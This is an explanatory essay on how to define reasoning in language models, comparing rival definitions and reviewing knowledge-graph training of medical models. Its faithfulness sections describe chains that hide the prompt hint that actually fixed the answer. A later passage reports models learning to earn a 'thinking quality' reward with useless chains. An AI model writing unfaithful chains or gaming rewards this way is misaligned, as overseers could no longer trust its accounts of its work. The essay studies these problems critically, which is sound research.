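# Defining reasoning in language models as coherent intermediate chains that follow the structure of a domain

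## The definition, its parts and its rivals

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Many such models now write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, and researchers and companies commonly call these steps "reasoning". Whether the word fits depends on how we define it. Under one definition, a model reasons when it writes intermediate steps that have a structure, cohere with one another, and follow the concepts and relations of the subject. Readers can start applying this definition with only the model's output. But the definition also assumes that the answer came from the steps, which the output alone cannot confirm.

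### How models came to write chains

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop produces everything a model writes, including the answer. The chain, also called the "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace", consists of the tokens between the question and the answer. A step is a unit of the chain that a reader can check or edit by itself, usually a sentence or an inference.

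In *LLM Reasoning*, a lecture at Stanford, Zhou (2025) gives the example of joining the last letters of the words in "artificial intelligence". A model can reply "le" at once, or it can first write that "artificial" ends in "l", that "intelligence" ends in "e", and that the two together make "le". Zhou labels the first reply "no reasoning" and the second "reasoning". His definition requires only some intermediate tokens between input and output.

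Writing out intermediate chains began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 people found models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or told the model to "think step by step". Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write chains without such a prompt. A common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer, and training makes the token sequences that led to accepted answers more likely. Because the check usually ignores the chain, training favours whatever in the chain helps the model reach an accepted answer, and does not require the chain to be true or even readable.

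Elementary probability gives a compact way to write down what such a model does. Take a question from medicine. A patient has had diabetes for many years and is now anaemic, meaning short of healthy red blood cells; which complication of the diabetes best explains the anaemia? The expected answer is kidney disease, because diabetes predisposes to kidney disease and kidney disease causes anaemia. Let *q* be the question, *c* a chain and *a* an answer. Then

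$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, c)$$

The sum runs over every chain the model could write. The probability of each chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Nobody computes the sum because there are too many possible chains. A user sees one chain, sampled with probability *p*(*c* | *q*), and one answer sampled after it.

Suppose that only two chains are possible. With probability 0.7 the model writes a chain about the kidneys, and then answers "kidney disease" 95% of the time. With probability 0.3 it writes a chain about diet, and then gives that answer 20% of the time. The total probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. The total would be the same if the model gave the answer with probability 0.725 after either chain. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model that writes a chain and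 then an answer, even if the chain makes no difference. The chain matters only if *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) changes from one chain to another. Even then, the earlier steps may have no effect, because a chain whose last line already states the answer can change the model's answer through that line alone.

### Four stated claims and an unstated one

Taken apart, the definition makes four claims about a model that reasons:

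1. There are intermediate tokens between the question and the answer.
2. The tokens are structured: they fall into steps, and later steps build on earlier ones.
3. The steps cohere: they follow from the premises and from earlier steps, do not contradict each other, and bear on the conclusion.
4. The steps reflect a domain abstraction, meaning an explicit set of concepts, relations and rules for the field, such as a knowledge graph or a formal proof language.

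The definition combines parts from different sources. The minimal requirement, that there be intermediate tokens, comes from Zhou's lecture. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, come close to the requirements of coherence and domain structure when they call a chain valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) emphasize abstractions most strongly. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, they argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where rigorous abstractions already exist.

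The definition's unstated claim is that the answer depends on what the chain contains. Without that claim, the definition describes only a style of writing. Someone who reads a good chain and concludes that the model reasoned well is assuming this dependence, and would presumably drop the conclusion on learning that it was absent.

The medical question shows how little the text settles. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of head, relation and tail, and the reference path here (the sequence of relations that leads from the question to the correct answer) has two of them: (diabetes, predisposes to, kidney disease) and (kidney disease, causes, anaemia). Imagine a model that writes:

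> Long-standing diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the kidney, so chronic kidney disease is likely. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red cells. Too few red cells means anaemia. The complication is kidney disease.

Suppose also that changing this model's steps changes its answer. If a researcher replaces the kidney steps with steps about poor absorption of vitamin B12, the model continues from the new steps and names a different complication. This chain satisfies all five claims.

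A second model receives the same question with one more line in the prompt: the referring doctor suspects the kidneys. It writes:

> Anaemia in a patient with diabetes can have several causes. Diabetes often leads to chronic kidney disease, and diseased kidneys no longer stimulate enough red-cell production. That would account for the low count, so the complication is kidney disease.

This chain reads as well as the first and follows the same reference path. But suppose that the doctor's line determines the answer. A researcher can rewrite or delete the steps and the model still answers "kidney disease"; if the line names the thyroid instead, the model answers "thyroid disease". The four stated claims are true of this chain, but the unstated one is false. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the text, because the second model could have written the first model's chain word for word.

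### Plausible, faithful, or merely useful

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap with two terms from research on explanations (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects the causal process that produced the output. Both medical chains are plausible, but the second is not faithful because it leaves out the doctor's line and includes steps that did not contribute to the answer as if they had led to it.

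It would be natural to infer that the first chain must be faithful because the answer depends on it. Levy and colleagues deny that this follows, and their reason lies in how generation works. They describe the model as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more. The sequence starts as the user's input, S₀, and each cycle appends the new token:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

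where ⊕ joins the token to the end. Each call to M can do only a limited amount of computation. A problem that needs more must spread over several cycles, and what one cycle hands to the next is the sequence of tokens.

Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but they might do several sums in their head and write only the last, or use abbreviations that a visitor wouldn't understand. They would need the board to solve the problem, but what they wrote on it would be a poor account of how they solved it.

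Levy and colleagues do not count the key-value cache as memory that persists between cycles. The cache stores some of a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, and later cycles read from it. To the obvious objection that this is persistent memory, they reply that the cache only saves computation, because it contains nothing that the model would not compute afresh from the same tokens.

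The "sole carrier" claim is right as a statement about information, but it needs two qualifications. First, being recomputable does not distinguish the cache from the chain. Levy and colleagues treat the random seed used for sampling as part of the call, to make M a proper function, and on that assumption the whole chain can also be recomputed from the question alone. The difference is that one pass over the tokens rebuilds the cache, whereas rebuilding the chain means running every cycle again in order, so the written tokens preserve the results of serial work. Second, the activations at earlier positions can hold intermediate results that no token spells out, and later cycles can use them, either from the cache or by computing them again, so "sole carrier" does not mean that every result the model uses appears in the text.

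Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, in which each term is a sum of products of earlier terms, to show how a sequence can drive a computation without explaining it. A simple function that receives the terms so far and appends the next will produce 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs all the earlier terms to reach 42, but they don't explain how it got there because they don't state the rule that connects them. The list may also be incomplete. A function that computes two terms per cycle and writes only the second would reach 42 in three cycles. The symbols also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. A function that adds 10 to each term before writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work equally well.

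The Catalan functions show that private codes are possible, but not that language models write in them. For the claim that chains are in fact unfaithful, Levy and colleagues rely on earlier experiments by other groups. This leaves open the possibility that learning from enormous amounts of human prose inclines models to use words in a chain roughly as people do. If so, someone who reads the chain as English would recover at least part of the state, though experiments would have to determine how much.

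Tests of faithfulness measure two different things, reliance and disclosure. Reliance is the degree to which the answer causally depends on the chain, and the definition's unstated claim is about reliance. Disclosure is whether the chain mentions a factor known to have changed the answer. Nwadike and colleagues report an argument by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) that many tests conflate the two, treating a chain as having no causal effect because its account is incomplete. In the medical question, suppose the doctor's line pushes the model into writing about the kidneys, and the answer depends on those steps. Reliance is then high, but disclosure is absent because the chain never mentions the doctor. Conversely, a chain could quote the doctor's suspicion and follow it with three sentences of physiology that a researcher could delete without changing the answer.

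### Reasoning as exact rule application

An operational definition describes a thing by the procedures people could use to observe and measure it. The American Psychological Association's example is anxiety, which a psychologist might define by a test score, withdrawal from a situation, or activation of the sympathetic nervous system. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. Defining anxiety by a thermometer reading would be operational but would lack construct validity.

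Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, argue that many papers on AI reasoning never define the reasoning they claim to measure, so nobody can tell whether their benchmarks measure it. They define reasoning as a process of selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence. In the formal version, the reasoner's state at each time *t* consists of beliefs, evidence and a set of rules. Each step applies a rule from the set to the current beliefs and the newest evidence to produce the next beliefs. Further rules may revise the rule set, and a system can learn its rules from data instead of having people write them by hand.

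Under this strict definition, a step is valid only if it comes from applying a rule, and the system must apply the rule in full every time, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A suitable rule for the medical question would be that if X predisposes to Y, and Y causes Z, then Y is a candidate explanation of Z in a patient with X. A system that applies this rule to the two triples is reasoning, but one that usually produces the same result and departs from it when the disease names are unfamiliar is imitating reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch call the second kind of system a "reasoning zombie", after the philosophers' zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.

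Validity in this sense is separate from truth. If one of the triples were false, the step would still be valid; it would fail to be sound, a word Lawrence and Maasch keep for valid steps from true premises. Validity is also separate from good judgment. A system that picked its rules at random would be reasoning, so long as it applied each of them exactly. (Nwadike and colleagues use "valid" differently, for chains whose written steps are correct, so the two papers can give opposite verdicts in the same word.)

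Lawrence and Maasch reject the view that reasoning is a chain of thought. They argue that a chain is a mode of expression and need not record the application of any rule. It can resemble a stream of consciousness, which is also serial text and may have no logical progression. They add that reasoning does not require natural language, and Wang (2026) agrees in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, which locates reasoning mainly in the model's hidden states.

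The main weakness of the rule-based definition is its breadth. Lawrence and Maasch concede that a program which answers "4" to every question satisfies it vacuously. They also count a very simple language model, which predicts each word from counts of which words follow which, as doing valid probabilistic reasoning even when the resulting text is false. If the rules are the matrix multiplications inside the network, every modern language model reasons all the time. If the rules are those of medicine or logic, somebody has to show that the network implements them without exception, which is very hard for a system with billions of learned parameters. The definition does not specify the level at which to look for the rules, and most of the disagreement about whether models reason is about that level. Lawrence and Maasch leave the choice to the researcher. Their checklist for authors requires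 rules specific to the domain and a process that is useful and nontrivial "beyond standard ML inference", but they take no position on whether current models pass.

Lawrence and Maasch (2026) keep the definition in their later presentation, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, part of *What is AI reasoning?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The new title drops the reference to zombies and adds learnability, perhaps because the most likely objection was that rules belong to an older kind of AI that people programmed by hand.

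### Reasoning as correct answers, and as search

Most published comparisons of models use a simpler measure, the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes this reasoning performance, which concerns outcomes, from reasoning behaviour, which concerns the process. Lawrence and Maasch hold that right answers are insufficient evidence of reasoning, because a system can also reach them through memory or guesswork. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about school mathematics. A model may have to work out a problem if it has seen only three of that type, but may solve it by something closer to muscle memory if it has seen ten thousand, and it gets the same score either way.

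There are still good reasons to judge reasoning by its results. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how it was found. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute draws a comparison with AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts protein structures through statistical associations nobody understands, and that seems to work. But she adds that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system even where its answers are hard to verify. Lawrence and Maasch accept that an imitation of reasoning is sometimes good enough, and demand real reasoning only in cases such as medicine and policing, or for inputs unlike those used to test the system.

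Nwadike and colleagues propose a third rival definition, that reasoning is search. The system connects the concepts in the question to those in the answer by moving through intermediate concepts. This counts as search when both the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on the state the system has reached. They contrast search with memorisation, which reproduces text from training, and with what they call comprehension, which needs only association. One of their examples of comprehension is a question about where Sammy should go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options.

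Written chains are important under this definition because a single pass through a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, has a fixed depth, so it cannot in general carry out a search whose length grows with the difficulty of the problem. Writing tokens removes the limit. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer which may write *t* tokens before answering can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) *t* steps. They grant that reasoning may also happen internally, but recommend evaluating external chains because outsiders can inspect them.

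Lawrence and Maasch object that search is one way to organise reasoning, not part of its nature. They quote Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1983 that search is concerned with discovery and reasoning with proof, and they offer the hard-coded algorithm as a case of reasoning without search. This example doesn't count against Nwadike and colleagues, whose definition of search requires only that each step and the decision to stop depend on the current state. A Turing machine meets both conditions. The two definitions of reasoning disagree about other cases. A procedure that applies the same three exact rules in the same order to every input is reasoning for Lawrence and Maasch, but not for Nwadike and colleagues. A system that works its way to an answer by rough, fallible steps, and stops when it gets there, is reasoning only for Nwadike and colleagues.

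A few cases bring out what each definition admits and the others leave out.

| Case | Correct answer | Exact rule application | Search | Structured, coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model recalls the right answer and writes no steps | Counts | Counts only if retrieval is a rule | Does not count | Does not count |
| A program prints "4" whatever the question | Counts when 4 is right | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
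| A theorem prover searches for a proof and prints only "true" | Counts if right | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| A model writes a good chain, but a hint fixed the answer | Counts if right | The chain is no evidence either way | The chain is weak evidence | Counts, unless the chain must drive the answer |

Only the chain-based definition has to accept the hint case on the basis of the text, and only it has to reject the theorem prover. Its advantages are that it considers the process and that applying it requires only the model's output and some knowledge of the field. But outsiders don't have the full output of the best-known commercial models. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports the same policy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. With its unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the chain, which two human experts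 had rewritten with the help of another model.

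## Whether a chain follows the structure of its domain

The definition requires a chain's steps to reflect a domain abstraction. To check this, a researcher needs the abstraction in a form precise enough to compare with text, usually a graph. Researchers have used three kinds of graph, which differ in how much of a chain a checker can verify.

### Graphs of facts, calculations and dependencies

In a knowledge graph, triples that share an entity join into paths. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, describe a path of *N* hops as a series of connected triples, which can be drawn as

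$$h_0 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} h_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} h_2 \;\cdots\; \xrightarrow{\;r_N\;} h_N$$

where each *h* is an entity and each *r* a relation. The route from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia is one of their examples, with *N* = 2. Their graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies that treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as one concept and links concepts by relations such as "causes" and "may treat". Its triples are general statements. Kidney disease does cause anaemia, but a given patient's anaemia may have another cause, so a chain can recite a correct path and still end in the wrong diagnosis.

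A computation graph is stricter. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represent each value an algorithm produces on a particular input as a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49 by long multiplication, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying single digits gives 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. The 63 splits into a last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 28 gives 34, and joining 34 to 3 gives 343. The reasoning depth is the number of arrows on the longest route from an input to the output, here four (multiply, carry, add, join). Listing each value after those it depends on turns the graph into a chain, and a checker can then compare every line with the correct value.

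The third kind is the dependency graph, which shows which quantities in a problem depend on which others. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generate such graphs at random and turn them into school arithmetic problems, with one sentence per quantity, in shuffled order. One of their easy problems has six sentences about studios and backpacks at two schools, and the question is how many backpacks Central High has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round to 0 after 22. In the correct solution, each dance studio has 17 daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger bags, so Central High has 17 + 13 = 7 film studios. Each film studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 9 daypacks and therefore 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks, so the school has 7 × 22 = 16 backpacks. Two of the six sentences are about the other school, and a correct solution never uses them.

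Both groups trained models on chains that follow these graphs, with different results. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, and separately on worked solutions that spelled out the computation graph. Either way, the model was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on wider or deeper ones. They conclude that such models match fragments of graphs they saw in training and do not learn the procedure. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores (59% for GPT-4 on three-digit multiplication) are weak evidence about current systems. But a model that matches fragments can still write the same well-formed chain on familiar problems as a model that applies the rules, so a well-formed chain on such problems does not show that the model applied the rules.

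Ye and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on their synthetic problems. It solved 99% of new problems like those in training, and also solved problems that needed more operations than any in training. The model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions, because it has about 100 million parameters and the harder of the two datasets has at least 90 trillion solution templates. A transformer can therefore learn to follow a dependency graph, at least in a small artificial world with simple arithmetic. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the result carries over directly to models like GPT-4.

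The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. Before the model wrote the first word of a solution, probes could already read which quantities the solution would need. When the question came at the end of the problem, they could read which quantities depended on which even before the question appeared, including dependencies that no solution would use. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, but this model almost always wrote the shortest solution, which it could hardly have done without some way of identifying the irrelevant quantities. These chains therefore follow the domain's structure very closely, but they don't show how the model found the route through the graph, which it did before it started to write.

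### Why local steps can reach a distant conclusion

Writing out intermediate steps improves a model's answers even though it adds no new data about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to the way training data clusters. A Wikipedia page about a country usually names its capital, and a page about a city usually describes its climate, but a country's page rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model asked for the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it first writes "Paris".

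In general terms, suppose that *A* influences *C* only through *B*. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

If the training texts mention *A* with *B*, and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*, a model can learn how *A* relates to *B* and how *B* relates to *C*, but it has no direct evidence of how *A* relates to *C*.

In an invented example, each variable is 0 or 1, and *A* is 1 half of the time. *B* is 1 with probability 0.9 when *A* is 1 and 0.2 when *A* is 0. *C* is 1 with probability 0.8 when *B* is 1 and 0.1 when *B* is 0. The probability that *C* is 1 given that *A* is 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model whose training data never included *A* and *C* together might answer 0.5 for lack of a better estimate, or 0.485, the overall probability that *C* is 1, both of which are far below 0.73.

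A single chain does not carry out this sum. The model samples one value of *B*, writes it down, and then predicts *C*, which gives 0.8 after one value and 0.1 after the other. Prystawski and colleagues average over *M* sampled chains:

$$\hat{q}_S(C \mid A) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} q\big(C \mid b^{(k)}, A\big), \qquad b^{(k)} \sim q(B \mid A)$$

Here *q* is the model's probability and *b*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the value of *B* in the *k*-th chain. If nine chains out of ten contain *B* = 1, the average is (9 × 0.8 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.73. The researcher chooses the intermediate variables in scaffolded generation, and the model chooses them in free generation. Direct prediction skips *B* and uses *q*(*C* | *A*).

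They prove that the scaffolded estimate has less bias than the direct one when the variables form a line and training shows only neighbours together. The proof assumes a training objective that also pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution. In the example, if each learned probability is a weighted average of the true value (nine-tenths) and 0.5 (one-tenth), stepping through *B* gives about 0.68, while direct prediction gives 0.5.

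They built ten random networks of 100 binary variables each and trained small transformers on samples from them. From each network they withheld 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not adjacent, so that no training sample contained both members of a pair. When each sample covered a neighbourhood of the network, models estimated the withheld relationships much better with intermediate steps than without. This advantage nearly disappeared when the samples contained almost every variable. It also depended on the neighbourhoods coming from the right network. When the variables that appeared together were neighbours in some other network, they had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain. Steps through irrelevant variables did not help either.

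This is good support for the idea behind the definition, since the steps helped only when they followed real dependencies. But the same experiments also show its limits. Direct prediction was almost perfect for related pairs that appeared together in training, so a model may not need the middle of a path if its training texts often mention both ends together. An incomplete path was also often good enough, since free generation was practically as accurate as scaffolded generation even though about 30% of its chains left open some route of influence between the two ends.

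### Training a model on paths from a medical graph

Dedhia and colleagues put the local facts, and worked examples of combining them, into the training data itself. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A program samples a path. It picks a starting concept with probability proportional to 1/(*f* + 1), where *f* is the number of times earlier questions used that concept, so neglected parts of the graph get their turn. It then walks one, two or three hops, choosing uniformly among the links that lead to a concept not yet on the path.
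2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives the path and writes a short patient story with a question and four options. The question should link the first concept on the path to the last. Simple rules discard malformed questions and poor wrong options.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the question together with the path and writes a chain that follows it.
4. Two models act as graders. They check that the answer follows from the story and the path, and that the path supports every claim in the chain. An item survives only if both accept it.

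The pipeline produced 24,000 tasks, spread evenly over the three path lengths. Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the chains and answers, and named the result QwQ-Med-3. They used the same method to generate a test set, ICD-Bench, which has 3,675 questions in 15 disease categories. Each category has 245 questions, of which 100 need two hops, 100 need three, 30 need four, and 15 need five.

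QwQ-Med-3 beat the open models in the comparison by 10 to 20 percentage points, and also beat two leading commercial models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller comparison in the same paper is more informative about structure. With the number of tasks fixed at 8,000 and computation held equal, training on three-hop paths worked better than training on single facts, and an even mix of lengths worked better still, although the three-hop set did better than the mix on the hardest questions. Since the number of tasks was constant, the gain must come from what the tasks contained, most likely the longer worked combinations.

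### Measuring how much of the path a chain contains

To see whether the chains follow the graph, Dedhia and colleagues turn each hop of a question's reference path into a sentence. A language model acting as judge then decides, hop by hop, whether the chain states it explicitly. Path recall is the share of hops it finds:

$$\text{path recall} = \frac{\text{hops of the reference path that the judge finds in the chain}}{N}$$

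They report recall, the share of the right hops that a chain contains, alongside accuracy. On two-hop questions and some three-hop ones, the untuned QwQ-32B had moderate recall but considerably lower accuracy. Both measures fell sharply on four-hop and five-hop questions. The tuned models were higher on both. The recall values appear only as dot sizes in a chart, so it is hard to say how large the gap between recall and accuracy was.

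Dedhia and colleagues conclude that the untuned model knows many of the facts but cannot combine them. They may be right, but recall measures only whether a chain states a hop. A chain can state one while rejecting an option, and a patient story often names some of the path's entities, so a chain can score higher by restating the story. The tuned models may also state more hops partly because they picked up the style of their training chains, whose writer could see the path. The untuned model's result is more useful for the definition because it shows that a chain can reflect the domain's concepts without making good use of them. The model's chains contained relevant relations and still led to wrong answers.

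### How far the gains extend beyond the graph

ICD-Bench was built with the same graph, question writer and filters as the training data. Dedhia and colleagues removed training questions that used exactly the same path as a test question, or nearly the same wording, but deliberately allowed paths to overlap in part. Unlike the models it was compared with, QwQ-Med-3 had therefore been trained on many of the triples that the test requires and on thousands of questions in the test's style.

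The comparison with commercial models was also uneven because Dedhia and colleagues scored o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single answer per question, while QwQ-Med-3 could generate up to 16 chains and take a majority vote. On other medical benchmarks, voting raised the untuned QwQ-32B's score by 1 to 7 points, so it could account for part of QwQ-Med-3's lead.

The claim that tuning helps most on hard questions also needs care. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the untuned QwQ-32B answered a question correctly in 16 attempts. Its score on the hardest group is therefore near zero by definition, and almost any change to the model would raise it.

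Four established medical benchmarks, which other groups wrote without this graph, give a fairer picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B, one answer | QwQ-Med-3, one answer | QwQ-32B, voting | QwQ-Med-3, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 | 87.09 | 85.39 |
| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 | 78.02 | 78.19 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 | 71.62 | 73.25 |
| MMLU, medical subset | 90.46 | 90.64 | 91.56 | 92.90 |

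Three scores rose, mostly by a little, and the largest gain nearly disappears when both models use voting. The score on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, fell by almost three points. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these benchmarks mainly test recall of facts, so they would barely show a skill at combining them. But licensing questions also often start from a patient's story, and a general skill at combining medical facts ought to help answer them. The evidence better fits a narrower gain, in knowledge of this graph and in answering questions written from it.

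### Several sound routes to one answer

One of the chains that Dedhia and colleagues print as an illustration of path-following shows a deeper difficulty. The patient is a 38-year-old woman with a history of migraine who has taken a contraceptive containing ethinylestradiol, a synthetic oestrogen, for ten years. A scan shows small bright spots in her brain, and the question asks for the most likely process behind them. The reference path is

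> ethinylestradiol → is a risk factor of → cerebrovascular accident → may cause → gliosis

A cerebrovascular accident is a stroke, and gliosis is a reaction of the brain's supporting cells to injury. QwQ-Med-3 correctly answers "reactive gliosis", but the abridged chain in the paper reaches that answer largely through migraine. According to the chain, oestrogen can affect migraine, chronic migraine often occurs with lesions of this kind, and slight losses of blood supply, too small to cause symptoms, may have injured the tissue and set off the gliosis.

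Recall measures how much of the reference path a chain contains, but the paper's text defines it by hops and the chart's caption defines it by entities. The printed chain names two of the three entities, ethinylestradiol and gliosis. A strict judge would find neither hop, because both involve a stroke and the chain never mentions one. A lenient judge might accept the small losses of blood supply as a kind of stroke and find both. The chain's recall can therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, and neither extreme has much to do with whether its medicine is sound.

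The model that wrote the question added the migraine to the patient's story, perhaps only for realism, and this created a second way to reach the same answer. Real cases contain many such details, and a doctor who reached the diagnosis through one of them would not be reasoning badly just because they missed the path that a program sampled.

Even arithmetic has a mild form of this problem. Someone can find 7 × 49 by working out 7 × 50 = 350 and subtracting 7, without computing any of the intermediate values in the long-multiplication graph. Dziri and colleagues note that multiplication has several algorithms and say which one they chose. The alternative route does no harm in arithmetic, because anyone can check each line by itself. In medicine, a claim such as "chronic migraine goes with lesions of this kind" needs evidence from outside the path, and possibly from outside the graph.

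Accepting any path that the graph supports would keep many sound chains from being rejected, but it would also let in poor ones. Dedhia and colleagues limited their training paths to three hops because longer ones often ran through weak relations that made little sense together. In a big medical graph, a long enough path connects most things to most other things, so requiring only that some path exists is a low standard. It is better to treat a reference path as one sufficient argument. If a chain follows it and shows that it applies to this patient, that is good evidence that the steps are sound. A chain that leaves the path may be just as sound, so somebody has to check it on its merits.

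### Using the path as a reward

The next paper from the group made the path a target of training. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 19,660 tasks from the same pipeline, and then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. For each training question the model writes two responses, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The formula adds a reward for the answer (0.1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong) to a reward for the chain:

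$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}, \qquad R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{at least two matches}],\ 1.5\big)$$

*T*(*r*) is the set of words in the chain, *T*(*P*) is the set of words in the names of the path's entities, and the indicator **1**[…] equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Another factor reduces the reward for repetitive text.

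If each word counts as one token, the gliosis path has four: "ethinylestradiol", "cerebrovascular", "accident" and "gliosis". A chain that contains all four earns the full 1.5, and one that contains only the first and last earns 0.9. The formula doesn't measure relations or order, so a chain stating that strokes never cause gliosis would earn the same as one stating that they do. Under these weights, a wrong answer whose chain contains all four words scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 for a right answer whose chain contains none of them.

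Even so, accuracy rose on ICD-Bench, where the 14-billion-parameter model reached 83.62%, against 75.95% for the same base model with fine-tuning alone. The gains were 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although training had used no path longer than three hops. Kansal and Jha also checked whether the model had memorised paths. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions that shared no triple with any training path and 78.4% on questions that shared a run of three triples, the reverse of what memorisation would produce.

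How much of the improvement came from the path reward is a separate matter, and here their tests on the smaller model are informative.

| Reward after fine-tuning (8-billion-parameter model) | Accuracy on ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, no penalty for errors | 79.46% |
| Answer only, heavy penalty for errors | 79.54% |
| Path and answer, no penalty for errors | 68.03% |
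| Path and answer, heavy penalty for errors | 82.20% |
| All reward types together | 55.21% |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and adding the path reward raised it by another 2.7. Combined with the milder answer reward, the path reward left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The path reward alone did about as well as the answer reward, but this doesn't clearly favour the path. The pipeline's questions link the first concept on a path to the last, so rewarding the model for naming the last concept often steers it towards the correct option. Kansal and Jha give one figure per setting, and the 2.7-point difference could shrink or grow if they repeated the training.

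The reward types in the last row include one for "thinking quality". Half of this reward depended on whether the chain was longer than 20 characters, and the rest on words such as "first" and "therefore" and on numbered lists. Kansal and Jha found that the reward was often unstable and that models learned to get it with useless chains. This is a small test of the definition's requirement of structure, and it suggests that models can easily produce the outward signs of structure when rewarded for them.

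The 14-billion-parameter model was most accurate on the five-hop paths, the longest, at 89.33%. Kansal and Jha read this as a sign that it had learned to combine facts. But if each hop were a necessary step with some chance of error, longer questions should be harder. One of their printed examples suggests another explanation. The patient is a 17-year-old girl in chemotherapy for Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and the question is what to consider before giving her something to restore her weight and muscle. The five-hop path passes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug, on its way to pregnancy and the anabolic steroid oxandrolone. The model's chain includes neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide. It goes from the fact that anabolic steroids can cause birth defects to the option about contraception. One fact was enough to answer a nominally five-hop question,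 so the number of hops is a doubtful measure of how much reasoning a question needs. The chain also falsely states that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, an error the path reward cannot detect.

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, repeated the approach with a graph of 19,755 triples that they extracted from a single neuroscience textbook and then expanded. They rewarded path words only when the answer was right, which removed the odd result in the earlier reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one-hop and two-hop questions and tested it on 3,000 questions of three to five hops. Average accuracy was 78.1% before training, 87.3% after fine-tuning and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. They did not report a version that rewarded answers alone, so their results don't show whether rewarding path words caused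 the last 2.2-point gain.

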